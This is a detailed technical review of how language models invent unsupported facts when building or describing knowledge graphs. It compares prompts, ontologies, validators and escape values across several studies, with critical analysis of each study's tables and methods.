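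One example starts from the triple (J.G. Ballard, place_of_birth, Shanghai). PaLM 2 correctly writes that the novelist was born in Shanghai, but adds that he lived there until he was eight, when his family moved to England. Ballard actually left for England at 15, after the Japanese army had interned him near Shanghai during the Second World War. A second version of the prompt, which asked only about Ballard, produced the same false age. Including the triple kept the birthplace right but had no effect on the error about his age.

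Li and colleagues present this paragraph as an improvement on text collected from Wikipedia, and it may well be one for training. GenKGC, one of their completion models, ranked the right answer first for 18.7% of queries without extra text, 19.2% with Wikipedia text and 20.4% with PaLM 2's paragraphs. They also tried Vicuna-7B, a much smaller model, which described Ballard as a "short king", apparently a garbled "short story writer". Its paragraphs still raised the figure to 19.9%. So generated text can help a completion model more than Wikipedia text does, even when it contains obvious errors.

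Models also add details when told to rely on the triples. *Multi-modal Knowledge Graph Generation with Semantics-enriched Prompts* (2025) gives a model two triples about Julian Glover's citizenship and asks for a short description based on them. The model calls him a British actor, which is true, but neither triple gives his profession. The paper treats such additions as useful enrichment, which is reasonable if the goal is a fuller description. In a graph where every statement must be traceable to a source, the profession would be an unsupported fact.

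### Telling the model to use only the graph

Iarosh, Panchenko and Salnikov (2025), in *On Reducing Factual Hallucinations in Graph-to-Text Generation using Large Language Models*, measured such additions. They asked four models to turn small sets of triples from the WebNLG 2020 test set into prose. Their simplest prompt was "Translate from graph to text". A stricter prompt told the model to discuss only items in the graph and use only information the graph contained. The final prompt kept this restriction and added worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and an instruction to check each fact.

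They scored the results with AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text contains all the information in another. Higher scores mean the triples support more of the description.

| Model | Simplest prompt | Final prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.891 | 0.951 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.883 | 0.944 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.896 | 0.902 |

All four scores rose, but Llama's rose very little. The final prompt changed several things at once, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the restriction. The paper reports full results only for these two prompts and illustrates the effect of the restriction with a single graph.

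That graph contains two triples about Nie Haisheng, which give his date of birth and his occupation as a fighter pilot. With the simplest prompt, Llama adds that he is "a professional aviator". With the restriction alone, it gives only the two facts. GPT-4o writes the same sentence in both cases and adds nothing. A restriction may therefore help weaker models more on easy inputs, although GPT-4o gained more than Llama from the full prompt.

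AlignScore has problems too. It gave P², a specialised system from 2020, only 0.151, although most of the facts in P²'s published examples are correct. In one example, P² gets five of seven facts about the film *English Without Tears* right, but names the composer as the writer and leaves out who composed the music. The low score may therefore reflect a fault in the measurement. Iarosh and colleagues did not have people check the results, though they acknowledge that human evaluation could also measure hallucination.

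Scoring descriptions by their resemblance to human ones would not solve this. P² scored highest on one such measure, BERTScore, despite its errors. WebNLG's human descriptions, like its reference triples, can contain unsupported details. One calls the Turkish art historian Nurhan Atasoy "he", though the triples do not give Atasoy's gender and she is a woman. P² makes the same mistake, which brings its description closer to the human text, while GPT-4o avoids the pronoun.

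### Notes that the model writes for itself

The LLMpedia project, in which models write encyclopedia articles from memory, provides the largest check of long descriptions. In a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, 567 subjects had a Wikipedia page. Saeed and Razniewski found that these pages supported 68.4% of the sampled claims, contradicted 1.2% and were inconclusive on 30.5%.

Some of the unsettled claims are true. Of the ten claims sampled from the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supports four and leaves six unsettled. Saeed and Razniewski searched a selection of other reliable websites and found support for five of those six. This one page was chosen for a demonstration, so it does not show what share of all unsettled claims other websites would support.

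Before the main run, they tested whether notes made the articles more accurate. In some versions, GPT-5-mini first wrote a fact sheet with a summary, alternative names and individual facts, keeping only facts for which it rated its confidence at 0.75 or higher. It then wrote the article with this sheet available. A separate *calibrated* prompt asked the model to attach a confidence score to each linked entity in the article. The results come from 500 articles per version.

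| Prompt | Supported | Contradicted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.5% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| Calibrated | 89.7% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Standard with fact sheet | 93.0% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Calibrated with fact sheet | 93.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% |

The fact sheet reduced the share of unsupported claims from 10.5% to 7.0%. The calibrated prompt made almost no difference, probably because the program used the scores to decide which linked entities should get their own articles, not to remove doubtful statements. With a larger reasoning budget, the standard prompt's share of contradicted claims rose from 4.5% to 8.2%, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to speculative detail. The improvement from Iarosh and colleagues' final prompt may therefore not have come from its step-by-step reasoning.

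These rates are useful mainly for comparing prompts, since the standard prompt's contradicted share is almost four times that of the main sample. Still, the improvement is the closest thing to evidence that notes in the prompt make a description more accurate. The sheet added no new information, because the model wrote it from the same memory as the article. Perhaps the sheet makes the model more likely to use facts it recalls well. The study did not measure whether articles written with the sheet also contained fewer facts or more familiar ones.

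A fact sheet that the model writes from memory cannot correct a mistake about which entity a name refers to. If "Dresden" in the graph refers to the town in Maine but the model interprets it as the German city, the sheet and the article will both describe the city. LLMpedia's check would probably miss this because it searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so it would find pages about the German city and mark the claims as supported. An outside description can prevent the mistake, which is why GPTKB 2.0 stores one for each entity.

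LLMpedia also merges subjects that have exactly the same name, so the second of two subjects named Dresden never gets an article. A low rate of contradicted claims is therefore weak evidence of how often a model describes the wrong namesake.

### When the existing text is the problem

Staying close to an existing text does not guarantee accuracy. Saeed and Razniewski compared articles they had GPT-5-mini write from memory with those in Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, on 1,000 of the most edited Wikipedia subjects. Grokipedia's wording was about twice as similar to Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia contradicted 1.8% of its claims, compared with 0.8% of GPT-5-mini's. Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long, so they may include more obscure claims. xAI has also not disclosed how it produces them, so it is unclear whether rewriting caused the errors.

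An existing description can also be about the wrong entity. In the Ballard example, the old description attached to Shanghai was of a 2010 thriller starring John Cusack, not the city. PaLM 2 described the city correctly because its prompt contained the triple about Ballard's birthplace and not the old description. If Li and colleagues had asked for a summary of the old text, as CP-KGC does, a model that followed the instruction would have accurately summarized the film, and the entry for Shanghai would have been wrong even though the model had invented nothing.

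Triples can also be wrong, as in one graph that records the American singer Aimee Mann as having played for Everton, Wolverhampton Wanderers and the England football team. *Multi-modal Knowledge Graph Generation with Semantics-enriched Prompts* reports that the model identified these triples as inaccurate when asked to describe her. It could do so because it had other information about Mann. For an obscure person, it would have little information to contradict the football career, and the instruction to rely on the supplied text would lead it to repeat the mistake in the new description.

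Including a few of the entity's triples in the prompt with the old description would make some of these mismatches easier to detect. A film cannot be somebody's birthplace, so the Shanghai entry's description and triples contradict each other. CP-KGC's prompts supply only the name and the old text, or the old text alone, so the model cannot detect the conflict.

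## Does putting the ontology in the prompt reduce unsupported facts?

Putting an ontology in the prompt tends to make models use the right names for relations, and it usually brings their output closer to a reference graph. There is much less evidence that it reduces unsupported facts. No study appears to have given one model the same texts with and without an ontology and then counted the triples that the texts do not support. The closest is a September 2026 experiment, in which the output from the strictest ontology prompt had few unsupported subjects but matched the reference graph worst. If the ontology has gaps, a model may also drop a fact that has no matching relation or record it under the wrong one.

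### What each part of the prompt can rule out

Tiwari and colleagues tested a typical ontology prompt. It gives each relation's domain and range and a worked example, requires an exact quotation, and asks for confidence scores in strict JSON (a structured text format). The table applies these parts to the Einstein sentence. Each part works only if the model follows it or a program enforces it.

| Part of the prompt | A triple it rules out | A triple it lets through |
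|---|---|---|
| List of relations that has "spouse" but not "marriedTo" | (Albert Einstein, marriedTo, Mileva Marić) | (Albert Einstein, spouse, Mileva Marić) |
| Domain and range | (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, 1879) | (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, Munich) |
| Worked example and format rules | Any triple with a missing part | Any complete triple, supported or not |
| Exact quotation | (Albert Einstein, nationality, Swiss), because no words in the sentence support it | (Albert Einstein, developed, Ulm), with the whole sentence as the quotation |

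Only the quotation links a triple to the source text. The list of relations and the type rules would be the same for a sentence about Marie Curie, so they contain no information about what this sentence says about Einstein.

*Kastor* (2025), a study of small models trained to extract facts, has an error category for values that fit a relation's range but do not appear in the text and cannot be inferred from it. The standard example is a plausible but invented year of birth. Another category covers values that appear in the text but belong to a different relation.

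Type rules are better at catching a badly chosen relation. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) reports a manual review of 50 errors. In one, the model linked Mozart to Salzburg with "notable work" instead of "place of birth". In another, it linked Lyon to Rhône, a French department, with "country". A program that checked each relation's range would catch both, since Salzburg is not a work and Rhône is not a country. It would miss a third kind of error in the review, in which the model reversed the link between a region and an area inside it. Both are administrative areas, so the triple would pass the check in either direction.

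A program also has to check that each quotation appears in the source text, because a model can invent a quotation as easily as a fact. Even a real quotation may not support the fact it is attached to.

### Three prompts and a validator

Tiwari and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model from 2024, on the 29 ontologies of Text2KGBench. They gave it three prompts and pooled the results:

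- The schema-constrained prompt is the one described above.
- The tree-of-thoughts prompt builds up a set of triples in two steps. At each step the model proposes up to two triples, and a second call scores the set from 0 to 1 for its support in the text and its fit with the ontology. The program abandons any set that scores below 0.7.
- The relaxed prompt asks for plain triples that use the ontology's relations, without scores or quotations.

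A validator, which is a set of fixed rules and not another model, then decides which triples enter the graph. A triple needs to pass one of three filters:

- The agreement filter accepts a triple if at least two prompts produced it and its subject and object both closely match words in the text.
- The evidence filter accepts a triple whose quotation scores at least 0.9. A quotation earns 0.40 if it contains the subject, relation and object together, 0.25 each for the subject and the object, and up to 0.10 for its length relative to the text.
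- The fallback filter scores how well the subject (0.50) and object (0.40) roughly match the text, plus 0.10 for general overlap in wording.

The next table shows the results when the researchers left parts out. Each cell gives the result on the benchmark's DBpedia sentences, then on its Wikidata sentences.

| Version | F1 | Subject hallucination | Relation hallucination | Object hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
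| Schema-constrained only | 0.42 / 0.29 | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.11 / 0.13 |
| Tree-of-thoughts only | 0.65 / 0.54 | 0.13 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Relaxed only | 0.66 / 0.50 | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 0.20 / 0.10 |
| Tree-of-thoughts and relaxed, no validator | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.01 / 0.07 | 0.20 / 0.13 |
| All three, no validator | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.08 / 0.14 | 0.18 / 0.15 |
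| All three with validator | 0.69 / 0.54 | 0.12 / 0.17 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.05 |

(The paper gives 0.14 for relation hallucination in the fifth row, but its own conformance figure of 0.83 implies 0.17.)

The schema-constrained prompt had the lowest subject hallucination of the three prompts, but it also produced the most relations from outside the ontology and had by far the lowest F1, so it seems worse overall. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that schema constraints are not enough without a validator.

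The table can't support that conclusion, because the prompts did not all use the same model. The researchers ran the schema-constrained prompt on the base model and the relaxed prompt on a version they had fine-tuned on the benchmark's training sentences. For the tree-of-thoughts prompt, they used the fine-tuned version to propose triples and the base model to score them. Fine-tuning teaches a model how the annotators name relations and which facts they record, which should raise F1 and lower relation hallucination whatever the prompt.

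Fine-tuning may also have taught the model to add names. An automatic process assigned triples to the benchmark's Wikidata sentences, and Tiwari and colleagues note that some of these sentences don't mention the entities in their triples. The team then had another model, Qwen2.5-14B, write additional training triples, and kept those whose relations were in the ontology. Training on sentences paired with triples like these can teach a model to name entities that the sentence leaves out. That would fit the subject hallucination rates on the Wikidata sentences, which were 0.02 with the base model and 0.17 with the prompts that used the fine-tuned one.

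The low rate under the schema-constrained prompt has at least three possible causes: the demand for a quotation, the lack of fine-tuning, or a tendency to write fewer and safer triples. Running every prompt on both models would separate the first two, and reporting recall for each prompt would help show whether the third contributes.

### What did the validator remove?

The validator cut object hallucination from 0.15 to 0.05 on the Wikidata sentences, the largest improvement in the experiment, but only from 0.18 to 0.16 on the DBpedia sentences. Some of the improvement arises because the filters mostly check whether a triple's names are in the text, which the hallucination score also checks. Discarding triples with missing names therefore improves the score whether or not the remaining triples are supported.

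None of the filters tests whether the text states the relation. For example, the nonsense triple (Albert Einstein, developed, Ulm) passes the evidence filter if the model quotes the whole sentence, because the sentence contains all three parts. The correct triple (Albert Einstein, birthPlace, Ulm) scores at most 0.60 and fails, because the sentence contains "born in" rather than "birthPlace". The correct triple can still pass another filter, and the program may match relations more loosely than the paper describes.

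When the researchers added the validator, subject hallucination rose from 0.09 to 0.12 on the DBpedia sentences and from 0.10 to 0.17 on the Wikidata sentences. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the increase to the fallback filter, which keeps triples with loosely matched subjects that the system would otherwise discard. This can't fully explain the increase, because the version without the validator discards nothing. A filter can raise the rate only if it removes a larger share of the triples with supported subjects than of those with unsupported ones. For example, if 10 of 100 triples have unsupported subjects and the validator keeps 50 triples, including 8 of those 10, the rate rises from 10% to 16%. The validator may have removed many triples that only the schema-constrained prompt had produced, which had well-supported subjects but often used relations outside the ontology.

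The schema-constrained prompt also added little to the final graph. On the DBpedia sentences, the other two prompts alone, with no validator, reached an F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.69 for the full system. On the Wikidata sentences, the tree-of-thoughts prompt alone matched the full system's F1 of 0.54.

Comparisons with older systems don't isolate the effect of the ontology either. Over the 19 DBpedia ontologies, average object hallucination was 0.16 for the full system and 0.29 for Vicuna-13B, but average subject hallucination was nearly the same (0.12 and 0.13). Vicuna's prompt also contained the ontology, and Vicuna had not been trained on the benchmark.

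### MusicalWork and Space

On MusicalWork, one of the 29 ontologies, the full system's subject hallucination score was 0.54, against 0.32 for both Vicuna and the other 2023 baseline, Alpaca-LoRA. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to mismatched types, such as an album labelled as a musical work. But the score only checks whether the source text contains the subject, so a mismatched type alone should not raise it.

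Subject hallucination was also high on two ontologies that the paper singles out for their fall in object hallucination. It was 0.37 on Artist, compared with 0.03 for Vicuna, and 0.28 on City, compared with 0.04. A more likely cause is the way DBpedia names entities. It distinguishes works that share a title with a label in brackets, as in "Thriller (album)", and a model trained on DBpedia triples may add such labels when the sentence contains only "Thriller". If so, many of these subjects are correct and the text check is too strict. Nobody has published the individual triples needed to check this.

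On Space, the odd score was relation hallucination, which was 0.21 compared with 0.07 for Vicuna, even though the system's F1 of 0.76 was its best on the Wikidata ontologies. The researchers' explanation is more convincing here. They examined the failures and found sentences that state relations missing from the ontology, so the model lost points for extracting facts that the text supports. If it had followed the prompt perfectly, its hallucination score would have been better, but its graph would have contained fewer true facts.

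### The same model with and without an ontology

A few studies come closer to a fair comparison by changing the ontology while keeping the model the same. In *Ontology-grounded Automatic Knowledge Graph Construction by LLM under Wikidata schema*, Feng, Wu and Meng (2024) ran Mistral-7B on three test sets. They compared limiting the model to relations that correspond to those in the test set with having it derive its own list of relations from the documents. F1 was higher with the fixed list on all three test sets (0.66 against 0.60, 0.73 against 0.58, and 0.74 against 0.68).

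This evidence is weaker than it looks because the fixed list comes from the answer key, so it shows the model which facts the annotators were looking for. If the model finds a correct fact of another kind, it counts as an error. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the scores cannot measure the value of the extra relations. An unknown part of the gap therefore consists of supported facts that nobody had annotated.

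*OntoMetric* (2025) reports the largest difference. On five regulatory documents about companies' environmental and social reporting, extraction guided by an ontology reached a semantic accuracy of 64.8% to 89.9%, while extraction without one scored close to zero. The baseline failed because it assigned the wrong types to entities. But a model that isn't given the list of types is unlikely to guess their names, so the baseline's score is almost no evidence of whether its facts were in the documents. Even with the ontology, only 80% to 83% of the output satisfied the schema's rules.

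More detail about the ontology helps as well. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (Belfadel, Gagnant and colleagues, September 2026) tested open models on 80 incident reports from the French electricity grid. The basic prompt listed only the names of the types and relations. A fuller prompt defined each one and specified which types each relation links. With the fuller prompt, Gemma3 27B's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.57 for finding entities and from 0.51 to 0.70 for classifying the relations between them.

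These are large gains for a few lines of text, and they make sense for this material. Models tended to mistake a substation, such as "poste électrique 225 kV de Toulouse", for a place, and a definition helps prevent that. But the gains are mostly in labels. When the models had to produce whole triples from the reports, the best F1 was 26%, even with the definitions. Belfadel and colleagues do not report how many of the wrong triples were unsupported and how many only differed in wording from the annotators' version.

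Ontologies also help models judge finished triples. *Ontology-Enhanced Knowledge Graph Completion using Large Language Models* (2025) tested a system that decides whether a given triple is true, and found that removing the ontology lowered its performance by 15.77% to 20.08%. Type rules can help more easily with this task than with extraction, because a triple that breaks the rules is probably false, whereas in extraction the model has to come up with the triple itself.

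### When the ontology contains the answers

Babaei Giglou, Burbach and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Parroting*, report that putting an ontology in the prompt significantly reduces hallucinations. They tested six models on 51 questions about the Pizza Ontology, a well-known teaching example with 100 classes. They gave each model the question alone, and then the question with the whole ontology in one of several file formats. The scores below measure how similar each answer is in meaning to the correct one, with 100 meaning identical.

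| Model | No ontology | Ontology in RDF/XML | Ontology in functional syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 39.7 | 34.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 39.5 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8 | 57.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 54.2 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45.7 | 60.3 | 50.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.4 | 55.2 | 39.7 |

Five of the six models improved with the RDF/XML version. But besides types and relations, the Pizza Ontology states which toppings go on which pizza, and one of the questions asks for the toppings of a Margherita. The test is therefore closer to looking up answers in the prompt than to extraction, where the ontology has a relation such as "hasTopping" and the facts are in a separate document. It supports the idea that supplying facts helps, which is different from showing that supplying a schema helps. A single invented topping also barely changes a similarity score.

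The failures in the table are more useful for extraction. The smallest model did worse with the ontology in either format, and in a third format, Manchester syntax, its score fell to 12.7. Babaei Giglou and colleagues suggest that small models can't make use of so much structured text. The largest Llama model gained nine points with one format and lost seven with another, although both contain the same knowledge. If a study tests only one format and finds no benefit, the format may be the reason.

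### Worked examples help more than instructions, and can leak

The most systematic study of these prompts is *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials*, from September 2026. The researchers tested 168 configurations, combining six open models with different instructions, ontology formats and worked examples. Domain experts approved a correct graph for each of the 111 test passages. The main score is the share of passages on which the model's graph was almost right, meaning correcting it took at most 10% of the effort of deleting it and starting again.

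Without worked examples, the best configuration scored 15.3%. With 15 examples, the best scored 45.9%. The real difference is probably larger, because 14 of the 111 passages contain nothing relevant, and a model that returned nothing for every passage would get those right and score 12.6%. Many of the configurations without examples scored exactly 12.6%, and several still did when the researchers doubled the permitted error. The best configuration without examples succeeded on 17 passages, so it may have extracted as few as three correct graphs, even though its prompt included the full ontology.

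Instructions made less difference. The detailed version asked for only facts from the passage, with domains and ranges respected and anything not in the text ignored. Across all configurations, it was no better than a simple request at the 10% threshold. It did help at looser thresholds when the prompt also had examples and gave the ontology in Turtle, a common format for triples. It helped some models more than others. With examples in the prompt, gpt-oss-20b went from 9.0% to 27.9% in one pair of configurations, while the larger gpt-oss-120b went from 37.8% to 38.7%.

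Every prompt in the study contained the ontology, so the study can't show what the ontology contributed. The score also combines missing facts with added ones, so a rise from 15.3% to 45.9% could come entirely from the models including facts they had previously missed.

Worked examples in the prompt can introduce unsupported facts. In *Ontology-guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Maintenance Short Texts*, van Cauter and Yakovets (2024) tested Llama models that are now old on short notes such as "cabin lights require replacing". The prompt contained an ontology with six relations and up to 150 similar notes with their triples. Most models kept to the six relations almost perfectly, but some of these extracted subjects and objects that were not in the note, many of which came from the worked examples. For instance, if an example mentions a leaking pump, the model may report a pump in a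 note about lights.

An ontology can't prevent this, because the pump is a valid object, but a search of the text can. When van Cauter and Yakovets deleted every triple with a name or relation that did not belong, the precision of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 0.48 to 0.58, while recall only fell from 0.70 to 0.69. Some of the deleted triples were harmless, because the check rejected "filters" when the note said "filter".

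In the same study, the hallucination score for the base version of Llama-3-70B is meaningless. The model had perfect conformance and no hallucinations of any kind, but its F1 was 0.04 because most of its answers were empty.

### When the right relation is missing

Supporters of fixed ontologies argue that a shorter list of relations gives a model fewer chances to make errors. The financial-reports study by Wesslund and colleagues fits that argument: a compact ontology gave lower hallucination rates than a larger one. Bian credits fixed schemas with precision and consistency, and consistent names make a graph easier to search.

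Critics reply that the list's usefulness depends on its coverage. Suppose an ontology has "profession" and "notableWork" but no relation for developing a theory. Given the sentence about Einstein, a model can leave out the theory of relativity, invent a relation called "developed", or record the theory as a notable work. The invented relation counts as a hallucination even though it preserves the fact. Omitting the fact doesn't worsen the usual conformance or hallucination scores, and neither does recording it under the wrong relation, as long as the names are in the text. Measuring recall would reveal the omission only if the annotators' own list included a suitable relation.

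Restricting a model to a fixed list of relations can make it miss every valid relation outside that list. For a competition to build ontologies from text, Mishra, Meena and colleagues (2026), in *pro-team at LLMs4OL 2026 Tasks Flagship and Reuse*, told Qwen2.5-14B to use just six relations, such as "is-a" and "part of", to stop it from inventing others. On one task, their system scored an F1 of 0.92 for assigning types to terms. For relations outside the basic hierarchy, it scored zero on both tasks they entered, because the prompt gave the model no way to express them. They don't know how many such relations the answer key contains. If there were very few, the restriction did little damage.

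A list of allowed types can also be too coarse. In *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning* (April 2026), Baldwin and Ghanavati had five models build graphs from three documents on AI policy, including the EU's AI Act. Each model did this once with a closed ontology of seven entity types, six relations and rules for which types each relation links, and once with labels it chose itself. Under the closed ontology, the models labelled between 47% and 57% of all entities "risk control". With free labels, the entities were spread more evenly across types, but one model created 47 types and used many of them only once.

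The two kinds of graph were about equally useful for answering 42 questions about the policies. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and graphs with free labels scored higher for three of the five models, but the biggest difference was 0.12 points. The models also received passages from the original documents when they answered, which would hide many faults in the graphs. Baldwin and Ghanavati did not check how many triples the documents support, so a graph full of unsupported triples might have scored nearly as well.

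Neither side has enough evidence, because the supporters' best results mostly measure labels and the critics' best examples involve very short lists. Both could be right, since a short list could reduce errors on the facts it covers and lose the rest. In practice, people revise their ontologies when they notice the losses. The experts in the irradiated-materials study extended their first version before the final tests, after finding it too limited to represent the articles' content. Bian describes another approach, a system called ODKE+ that shows the model only the part of a large ontology that suits the entity.

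Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their system on an incomplete ontology. It would take little work to take an ontology that covers a set of texts well, delete one relation that the texts often use, and run the same prompt again. Researchers could then count how often the model drops an affected fact, invents a relation for it, or assigns it to the wrong one.

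## What does a model do with a slot it has no evidence to fill?

Most tested models fill the slot with something plausible, and many do so even when the prompt lets them leave it blank. Offering an escape value, such as "None", worked in every trial for GPT-5.5 but made little or no difference to most small open models. In the closest test with graph facts, a small model could answer "None" but still named a city of death for 57 people who had none on record.

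A fixed template can include a field for a fact that does not exist, which is the opposite of an ontology that lacks a relation for a fact in the source. A template for people may include a place of death, which living people don't have, and one for countries may include bordering countries, which Mauritius doesn't have. In these cases, as with the spouse of someone who never married, the model should output no triple. If it gives a living person a city of death, the triple passes a type check, and a program reading the graph may infer that the person is dead.

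Leaving the slot blank is also correct when the fact exists but the source does not state it, or when a model working from memory has not learned it.

### One unanswerable question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how the format of an answer affects what a model invents. The main inputs were 40 social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The question was how people were reacting. The input could not answer it, so any description of the reaction was a fabrication. Thirteen models answered in three formats:

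- Free text, in which a model could explain that it had no replies to go on.
- A JSON form with an escape value in every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- A JSON form with no escape value, which required a sentiment from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation.

The table gives the share of answers that contained a fabrication, with the models that made most use of the escape value first.

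| Model | Free text | Form with escape value | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
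| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Usman concludes that the form itself causes the fabrication. That describes GPT-5.5 well, which fabricated in one of 40 free-text answers, never with the escape value, and every time with the required fields. But of the nine open models (all except GPT-5.5 and the Claude models), seven already fabricated in at least 88% of their free-text answers, so the form could add little. The free-text rates are also less certain because a judge model scored the prose, while a program scored the forms. The judge agreed with a second judge 93% of the time, but the published statistics imply about 82% agreement by chance alone.

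The escape value is more relevant to template design, and its effect varied widely. All nine open models still fabricated in 60% to 100% of cases, though Gemma 4 26B used the escape value in 16 of 40 trials and did better with it than in free text. Among the Claude models, Opus nearly always used it, Haiku did so in 42% of trials and Sonnet in 10%. Size does not explain the differences among the Claude models, because Sonnet is larger than Haiku. Usman attributes the differences to training, which is plausible, but the study did not compare training methods.

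A model given the form with required fields can avoid fabricating only by breaking the format. Haiku did this in all 40 trials, explaining in prose why it could not fill in the form, and Opus did it in 39 of 53. Software that expects JSON treats such a reply as a failure and may ask again. Opus filled in the form in 7 of 53 trials. At that rate, if attempts were independent, ten would produce at least one invented answer about three quarters of the time, and a program that retries until the form is valid would keep that answer.

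### Fields with no room for a disclaimer

A second test used 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The form asked for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quotation. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment in all 20 trials. For example, it reported that a customer was "frustrated" because the ticket had high priority and mentioned three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 trials but never invented a quotation, writing "no quote available" instead.

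The published fabrication rate for these tickets is 100%, because a ticket counts as fabricated if even one field is invented. Counted by field, the rate is 23 of 60, or 38%. Nearly all the inventions were in the fixed-choice field, where the model had no room to add a disclaimer.

Free-text fields make honest answers easier, but they don't necessarily keep invented entities out of the graph. A person will understand "no quote available", but a program that turns each field into a triple may create an entity with that name.

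The three Claude models never fabricated anything about the tickets, in any format. Haiku and Sonnet declined in prose instead of filling in the required form. Opus returned a short JSON object of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which software can at least read. When the researcher supplied the transcripts, these three models and GPT-5.5 filled in every required field correctly, so the refusals were a response to the missing evidence. But Sonnet had invented reactions to 90% of the posts. Its behavior differed so much between the two kinds of input that neither rate is a good guide to how often it would invent a value for a knowledge graph field such as a person's spouse.

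Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment and to state when they had no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, this cut fabrication in free text from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma models. Phi-4's rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned nulls, and Opus was already resistant. With only ten trials per model, Phi-4's true rate could still be as high as about 30%. The instruction also contradicted the form, so models could not comply with both. Testing the instruction together with an escape value would be more useful to template designers.

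### When a program enforces the format

A model's output may not follow a form that is only described in the prompt, so Usman repeated the test on posts with constrained decoding, which blocks any output that does not fit the form. The test used five open models, with 40 trials per model for each form. Without an escape value, the models fabricated a sentiment in 98% to 100% of trials, which was almost inevitable because every valid output had to contain one.

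All five models fabricated in every trial when an escape value was available. They could produce the escape value but rarely did. None used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Two used it for a fourth field, on how controversial the post was, in 12 trials altogether. Usman argues that the models use the escape value only where they don't have to give up a real answer. Controversy may also be harder to guess from a count of likes.

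Enforcement does not seem to have made these five models worse, since they had already fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials with the prompted form. The test did not include GPT-5.5, so it does not show whether a model that uses an escape value when prompted still does so under constrained decoding.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, tested 21 models on forms whose fields do have answers. The models filled in JSON forms using Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all provided as text. Every model passed the format check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of values exactly right. On the Wikipedia passages, GPT-5.4 almost always produced a valid form, but only 48.6% of its forms were correct in every field.

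Some of the errors are unsupported additions, as when "country music artist" in the source becomes "American country music artist" in the form. Others are changed values. In one meeting the target market was people aged 15 to 35, but a model recorded 25 to 35. Missing fields also count as errors, as does "United States" where the expected answer is "American", but these aren't inventions. Singh and colleagues work for the company behind Interfaze-Beta, one of the ranked models, which came sixth.

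In tests of three models on 115 meeting transcripts, enforcement changed value accuracy by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. A form that fails the format check scores zero for its values, so part of any gain could come from more forms passing. Dividing value accuracy by the pass rate gives a rough estimate of accuracy on the valid forms alone. Each cell shows the result without enforcement, then with it.

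| Model | Passed format check | Value accuracy | Estimated accuracy in valid forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% | 27.6% → 28.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% → 86.9% | 19.0% → 21.2% | 24.6% → 24.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% | 20.7% → 21.4% |

With the format enforced, the two Gemini models produced more valid forms, but the values in those forms were about as accurate as before (last column). This is to be expected, because the format rules contain no information about what people said in the meeting.

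Neither study used facts from knowledge graphs. Usman's inputs were artificial posts and tickets in English, and the benchmark's fields all had answers. The newest models in *PhantomFill* are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so its rates may not apply to newer models.

### People with no city of death

LM-KBC, a yearly competition, comes closer to real graph work. Entrants receive a subject and a relation and have to list every correct object, if there are any. *LM-KBC 2025*, by Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues, describes an edition in which everyone had to use Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without changing its weights or giving it outside sources. For three of the six relations, a subject might have no correct object: a person's city of death, a company's stock exchange and a country's land borders.

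The organisers' baseline prompt already told the model to type "None" if there were no answers, and it included a worked example with the answer "None". *ReWiSe* (Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq) reproduces the prompt.

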